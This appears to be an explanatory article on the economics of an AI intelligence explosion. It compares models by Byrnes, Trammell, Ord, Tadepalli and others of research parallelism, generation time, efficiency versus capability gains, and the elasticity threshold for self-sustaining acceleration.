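If 5,000 people worked for the 118 years in *AI 2027*, they would do 590,000 person-years of research. Steven Byrnes expects the real figure to be thousands of times smaller. He thinks superintelligence will come from a new paradigm that learns more like the human brain than language models do. Once that paradigm produced its first impressive results, dozens or hundreds of person-years might be enough to reach superintelligence.

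With 300 person-years of work remaining, 1,000 human researchers could finish in less than four months if they worked together efficiently. Such a take-off wouldn't depend on r, because it doesn't need AI to improve itself. It could also use the enormous number of chips that companies had already bought for language models. The transformer, by contrast, became hundreds of times as efficient as its predecessor only after training runs had grown for several years.

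One reply is Paul Christiano's general argument for a gradual take-off, which is that someone usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds a very good one. An early version of Byrnes's paradigm that did anything useful would attract money and researchers, who would do much of the remaining work before the paradigm overtook existing AI. Byrnes answers that the early versions might look unimpressive until very late, because language models would still be better at most tasks.

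The history of language models partly supports both sides. Most of the gain up to 2023 came from two discoveries, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, but the whole field probably put thousands of person-years into getting that far. Byrnes's figure also excludes the search for the new paradigm, which could take a very long time. Records from one paradigm can't show how much work the next will need, so his view is hard to rule out, but little direct evidence supports it.

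### How many researchers can usefully work at once?

The square-root and cube-root rules still imply that a company with enough researchers can progress at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. However many engineers a robot factory hires, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and some improvements depend on the results of earlier ones.

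AI research also has steps that must happen in order. A training run includes computations that depend on earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but don't necessarily finish any of them sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find.

Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling on the number of researchers who can be useful at any one time. If λ is 0.5, a ceiling of 10,000 would increase the time a company with a million AI researchers needs for the five-year gain from eight weeks to about 19 months, because 990,000 of them would add nothing.

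Better tools can raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator lets a factory test many changes at once, and software for coordinating teams of agents lets an AI company use more of them on the same project. How fast the ceiling rises then determines the course of the take-off:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the ordinary growth equation still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
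- If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation makes progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

In Trammell's model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. That prediction would also depend on how fast the ceiling rises, which nobody has measured.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with everything the old ones know and can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. A hundred Einsteins, as Trammell puts it, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but AI teams are currently much less varied.

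*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction of this kind will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve, because the more agents a company puts on a problem, the more work they lose and repeat.

Trammell suggests testing how well AI agents work in parallel by giving larger and larger groups of them a well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Fixing the time helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Experimenters could then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and see whether larger groups became useful.

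### How long each round of research takes

A take-off also needs time for one improvement to help produce the next. Ord calls this interval the "generation time".

Shrinking doubling times can mislead people into concluding that progress is heading for a singularity. If each generation improved on the last by a larger factor, efficiency would double faster and faster, even if every generation still took three months and there were only four a year.

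Four generations a year can still bring a very fast take-off. If each is twice as efficient as the last, efficiency rises 16-fold in a year, and if each is 5.6 times as efficient, it rises about a thousandfold. A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but whether it rules out a fast take-off depends on how much a laboratory can improve efficiency between training runs.

Training is the longest unavoidable step in improving AI software. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this delay. A company could keep improving one model after its main training, or use more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs. But efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to train a better model. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company with the same chips can either train an equally good model in half the time or put twice as much effective computation into a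 better one. Forethought tested a version of its take-off model in which part of each gain went into shorter training runs, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

Some loops are much faster. An AI agent can rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions in seconds, while a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. But Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model doesn't change. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the word "probably".

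Generation time is easy to measure, and Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report theirs, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A steady fall in those times would be a useful early sign of a take-off, since neither test scores nor staff numbers would reveal that fall.

### Smarter researchers or more of them?

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students could have done the same.

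Tadepalli's model has two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more research on the tasks that AI can already do. Capability gains increase the share of tasks that AI can do. People have to do the remaining tasks, and extra work on other tasks only partly makes up for a shortage of work on one.

If AI labour were unlimited, a company's total research would be

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

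where L is its human staff, α (alpha) is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how well work on one task can replace work on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the company can do at most about 6 times as much research as its staff could alone. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

Capability gains raise this limit, but they don't provide the labour needed to reach it. Suppose a company has enough chips for AI to do as much research as its human staff. Even if AI learned to do every task, the company's research would only double, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks. Only greater efficiency could increase it further.

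Anthropic has published a figure somewhat like α. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up sharply from 1% in March. If that were the true α, unlimited AI labour could only about double Anthropic's research. The reported share is probably too low, because staff report much larger speed-ups, presumably because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely.

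In this model each kind of progress has its own r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate relies on METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks that AI completes successfully half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months.

An explosion happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would occur, compared with 24% for everything else in the model combined. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress in language models disagree widely.

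The 49% is probably too high for a take-off on fixed hardware, because the model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that experiments need. Ord suggests that models based on efficiency alone give a lower limit, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But a model that assumes full automation isn't a safe lower limit, because if AI can't do some research tasks, those tasks could hold up progress however many copies a company ran.

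### When would acceleration sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a more general condition, which applies before AI has taken over all the research. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues point out that a software-driven intelligence explosion would need at least this kind of acceleration.

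The condition uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make research 0.6% more productive, and that 1% more productive research eventually leads to 1% better algorithms. The product of the two elasticities is 0.6, so each improvement leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades. With a single loop, the product must be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

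If r is 1, the paper's figures for current AI also give a product of about 0.6, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to reach the threshold.

A loop can speed up progress a great deal even when p, the product of its elasticities, is below 1. If outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, the growth equation implies that algorithms will eventually improve 1/(1 − p) times as fast as they would without the loop. That is 2.5 times as fast for a p of 0.6 and ten times as fast for a p of 0.9. If the supply of chips and people stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down.

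People often confuse these two situations because they use "recursive self-improvement" for both. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's co-authors, write that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

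In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) thinks the loop is much weaker, and would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. That corresponds to a p of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make long-run progress only 11% to 25% faster. So small a speed-up is hard to reconcile with METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, unless much of that acceleration was temporary.

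Smith (2026) lists the main reasons for this scepticism in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* AI could still automate only short pieces of research, each increase in its ability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September, but METR published strong evidence of it in November.

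Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last. This is what one would expect if ideas are getting harder to find, and it makes an explosion less likely. But it doesn't rule one out, since chip research also became much harder and its r was still well above 1.

Smith describes an opposing case from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by 2026 they were solving some of the most famous open problems. Patel expects a similar jump in AI research because it also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields, and because a computer can check the results. The comparison is convincing for work such as writing faster code, but weaker for new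 network designs that a company can test properly only in its largest training runs.
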